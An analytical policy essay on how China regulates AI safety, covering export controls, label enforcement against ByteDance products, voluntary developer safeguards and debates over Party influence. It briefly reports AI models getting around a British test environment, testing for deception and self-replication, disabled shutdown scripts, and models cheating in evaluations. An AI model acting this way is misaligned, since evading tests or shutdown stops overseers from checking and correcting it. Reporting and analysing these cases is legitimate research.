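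The exemption for online services fits more than one motive. A criminal abroad can ask an online model for help with an attack, so a rule aimed purely at misuse would have little reason to exempt such models. But a regulator worried about misuse might well start with downloadable weights, because a developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them, while it can block users of its own website.

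The draft's restriction to exports is harder to explain on safety grounds, because malicious code works as well against a Chinese hospital as an American one. The entries on computing clusters also have more to do with protecting Chinese technology than with preventing attacks. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to national security and competition with Washington. A few months earlier, a contributor to DigiChina's forum on Xi's Shanghai speech was unsure whether talk of such limits came from concern about alignment or from fear of leaking know-how; fear of leaks explains more of the published draft.

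While the ministries finish the list, companies must register certain exports in advance. By 22 October, six days after the proposal, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Unless the two companies had applied earlier, outsiders had little time to test the models for hacking ability. AI Safety in China concluded later that month that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

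### What regulators have punished

Enforcement has concentrated on content and labels. On 30 April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. After the first stage, it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content.

The authorities later targeted people who post AI-generated material, removing more than 98,000 accounts for publishing it without proper labels, according to OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database.

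The best-documented case against a developer also concerned labels. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI-generated content effectively. They were Jianying, the Chinese counterpart of the video editor CapCut; Maoxiang, which lets users create virtual characters; and Jimeng AI, which generates images and video. China Daily reported that the products had violated the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling. Local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. The CAC gave no details of the penalties, Reuters noted, so outsiders can't judge whether they were large enough to matter to ByteDance.

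The case still suggests that enforcement had become stricter. China Media Project had earlier found that the authorities seemed to ignore companies that removed watermarks for paying subscribers. Less than eight months after the labelling measure took effect, the CAC publicly named products of one of China's largest technology companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration concluded investigation into CapCut, Jianying, Maoxiang, and Jimeng AI* (2026) reasonably classes the case as content moderation.

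Filing totals give some idea of how widely the rules apply. The CAC counted 302 publicly available generative AI services that had completed national filing by the end of 2024, and 346 by the end of March 2025.

These records include no action against a developer over a model's dangerous capabilities. The CAC may have intervened privately, since it publishes little even about label cases. But the published rules give officials few grounds for a penalty. A company does not break any of the binding measures in the table merely by training a model with strong hacking skills and keeping it in the laboratory.

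### What developers do without being told

Some Chinese developers have guarded against cyberattacks in ways that no published rule required. Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026 but held back the weights and limited sensitive hacking features to vetted security partners. It also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights.

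The weights were public by 22 October, so the delay lasted at most ten weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once they were released, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A delay gives defenders time to repair flaws, but criminals can still use the same model to look for new ones later.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

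TC260's frameworks recommend keeping some dangerous material out of training, but Moonshot was free to ignore them. The export proposal came a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, too late to affect its training data. Moonshot may still have expected a rule, because officials were discussing limits on advanced models with AI companies by early July. It also had a more immediate reason for caution, since Kimi K3 had got around a British test environment in August.

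The safety commitments that 17 companies signed in December 2024 were also voluntary, as is participation in tests run by CAICT, the think tank linked to MIIT. CAICT relies on the AI Industry Alliance to recruit companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests have found high risks in some models, but CAICT usually publishes the results without names. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means that customers can't avoid the worst model and its developer faces no public pressure.

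Independent results do not suggest that voluntary practice is keeping up. In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI's platform for monitoring frontier risks showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. An earlier issue, #24, covered tests in which most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against cyberattacks.

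Other companies have taken smaller steps. Alibaba has published a safety report, as AI Safety in China noted in 2025, and ByteDance set up a safety department in 2026. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both stressed safety evaluation in public, according to Tsinghua CISS. These steps are weaker evidence than a delayed release, which loses a company customers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that leading chips are scarce in China for both safety evaluation and training, so a company that tests more may have to train less.

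### Whether Party texts caused the change

If Party texts had started this work, the first plans for it should have appeared after them. Several appeared before.

| Party text | Later step | Earlier sign of the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Plenum, July 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |
| Plenum, July 2024 | National standard for generative AI, April 2025 | TC260's version, February 2024 |
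| Study session, 25 April 2025 | Campaign against AI misuse, 30 April 2025 | The CAC's list of campaigns for the year, February 2025 |
| Study session, 25 April 2025 | Emergency guide, September 2025 | Public draft, December 2024 |
| Study session, 25 April 2025 | TC260's priorities on agents and guardrails, April 2026 | TC260's draft standards plan, January 2025 |
| Study session, 25 April 2025 | The three systems in the AI Plus opinions, August 2025 | None with such close wording |
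| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 | A framework every September since 2024 |

The January 2025 standards plan came before the April 2025 session, which makes the session a poor explanation for the plan but doesn't rule out Party influence. Xi himself announced the Initiative that Framework 1.0 was meant to implement. The plenum came six months before the standards plan and may have encouraged TC260 to include loss of control in it. Concordia AI also reported that one of China's top seven officials warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025.

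TC260's working group on AI safety is more likely to reflect Party direction, because it appeared after both the plenum and the session. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has tested models for deception and self-replication. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. TC260's priorities, published four days later, included humanlike services, agents, guardrails, data protection and the grading of AI applications. Work on agents and guardrails could reduce severe risks, but most of the priorities concern products in use.

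Party influence is clearest in wording, as in the AI Plus opinions and the preface to Framework 3.0. The substance has several other plausible causes.

In ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, the speaker attributed the change in Beijing's views largely to the development of AI, and partly to groups within China that had won the leaders' attention. DeepSeek's success probably contributed to both. The Carnegie Endowment found more discussion of catastrophic risk in China after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

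DeepSeek's rise also disrupted the swings between control and growth that Singer and Sheehan traced for the Carnegie Endowment. Afterward, leaders' confidence in China's technology and the strength of the economy moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. Leaders are more willing to regulate when they are confident in the technology, and more inclined to promote growth when the economy is weak. That could explain why officials issued so many instructions on AI safety but imposed so few burdensome requirements, though caution about a new technology would also explain it.

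Foreign events had the most visible effect on the export controls. On 12 June 2026 the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met domestic AI companies to discuss export limits or licences for advanced models. The officials were also considering making it an offence to steal or leak model technology, and restricting the funding of AI start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Neither the plenum's sentence on AI safety nor Xi's April 2025 remarks on risk mentioned exports. The most capability-based proposal of the period therefore owes more to rivalry with Washington than to either directive.

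The effect of diplomacy is harder to separate from other influences. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue about AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises a Chinese analysis from that time, which cited Mythos, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could bring the world to act. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI came up again when Xi visited the White House in September. TC260 had released Framework 3.0 earlier that month, but this was its usual yearly schedule, so the timing is not evidence that TC260 was preparing for the visit.

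Agencies also have their own interests. The commerce and science ministries could now use export law to gain a say over frontier models, which the CAC's powers over public services don't provide. Rivalry between agencies can produce rules quickly, but it can also leave nobody able to apply them. Writing about US-China talks, Asia Society warns that endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds. This warning could also apply to Xi's three systems at home.

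Judging by these dates, Party direction seems to have raised the status of AI safety and given officials shared terms for discussing it. The evidence that it produced any particular test, threshold or duty is much weaker.

### The case that content control is still the core

One argument that little has changed is that Chinese authorities mostly enforce rules on content, labels and public services. Chinese practitioners seem to agree. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reported that in May 2026, when Mythos was already prompting talks between the American and Chinese governments, people in the industry were still mainly concerned with model filing, content compliance, companion services, copyright and American chip restrictions. Concordia AI reported that a state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority. Human Rights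 in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* says that extensive political and ideological controls on generative AI continue while Beijing tries to shape the rules for the rest of the world.

One counterargument is that regulators enforce only the rules they have had time to write. Duties to label AI-generated media first took effect in January 2023, and the ByteDance case came more than three years later. On that timeline, the lack of frontier enforcement in 2026 is weak evidence about what the CAC will do by 2029. The filing system also gives the CAC forms, assessors and influence over every large developer, so it could add a test for dangerous abilities without building anything new.

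That reply is less convincing because drafters removed the sentence on deception and self-replication from the generative AI standard in 2024. Even if a test were added to the filing process, it would apply only when a company opened a service to the public.

### The case that frontier risk is moving into rules

Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI give more weight to the direction of change. TC260 listed loss of control last among ethical risks in 2024, but by 2026 it was describing disabled shutdown scripts. According to AI Safety in China, it has also published a 90-page report on agent safety that maps risks to abilities such as perception and planning. In November 2025, a central government white paper on arms control highlighted the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals. Concordia AI thought it was the first such document to do so, but said the government might simply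 have been promoting its role in an international workshop on the subject.

The speaker in the ChinaTalk interview said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but that the leaders "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". If that is right, one would expect a series of detailed but voluntary documents, because they let officials study the problem without committing themselves. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. This approach depends on Chinese officials having their own reasons to act at home.

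The main difficulty for this position is that little has become binding in more than two years. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* itself found that the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law introduced no new legal requirements, and that the September 2025 emergency guide did not explicitly address frontier risk. The Supreme People's Court's opinion on liability, the first finding in Yablonskaya's October 2026 monitor, is a legal change, but courts apply it only after someone has been harmed.

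Supporters can always reply that the rules are still coming, so their position needs a test. One possible test is TC260's planned standard on grading AI applications, which would support their position if a model's measured abilities alone could put it in the highest grade before anyone used it.

### The case that safety talk serves competition and diplomacy

Sceptics doubt that the language is about safety. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use talks on AI as a pretext to complain about American export controls. Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese side at the only earlier round, in Geneva in 2024, which achieved little. An American critic, in *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, argues that speeches about safety will not persuade American leaders while every Chinese frontier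 company has worse safety and transparency practices than xAI. For the critic, a sign of seriousness would be a binding law at least as strong as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

Open-weight release is the sceptics' best evidence. At least seven Chinese developers now publish the weights of highly capable systems, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the threat from Chinese AI. Kristy Loke, writing for Asia Society, describes openness as a strategic narrative for China. A government worried mainly about misuse would be uncomfortable with open release, because it gives up control over models that criminals can retrain. Rivalry with the United States is also a reason to avoid any limit that slows development, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an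 October 2025 essay by Elmgren, Singer and Guest.

The sceptics' account fits speeches and summits better than technical documents. TC260 had little to gain abroad from a 90-page report on agents. A purely diplomatic text also wouldn't need to explain how models cheat in evaluations, and doing so casts doubt on China's own testing methods.

The motive behind the export registration also matters less than the sceptics suggest. Officials may have designed it mainly to keep Chinese technology from rivals, but it requires developers to approach the government before releasing a model openly. If the final rules also required developers to submit an outside assessment of the model's hacking ability, China would have a binding check on open frontier models before release. The check would still not cover models that a laboratory keeps for its own use.
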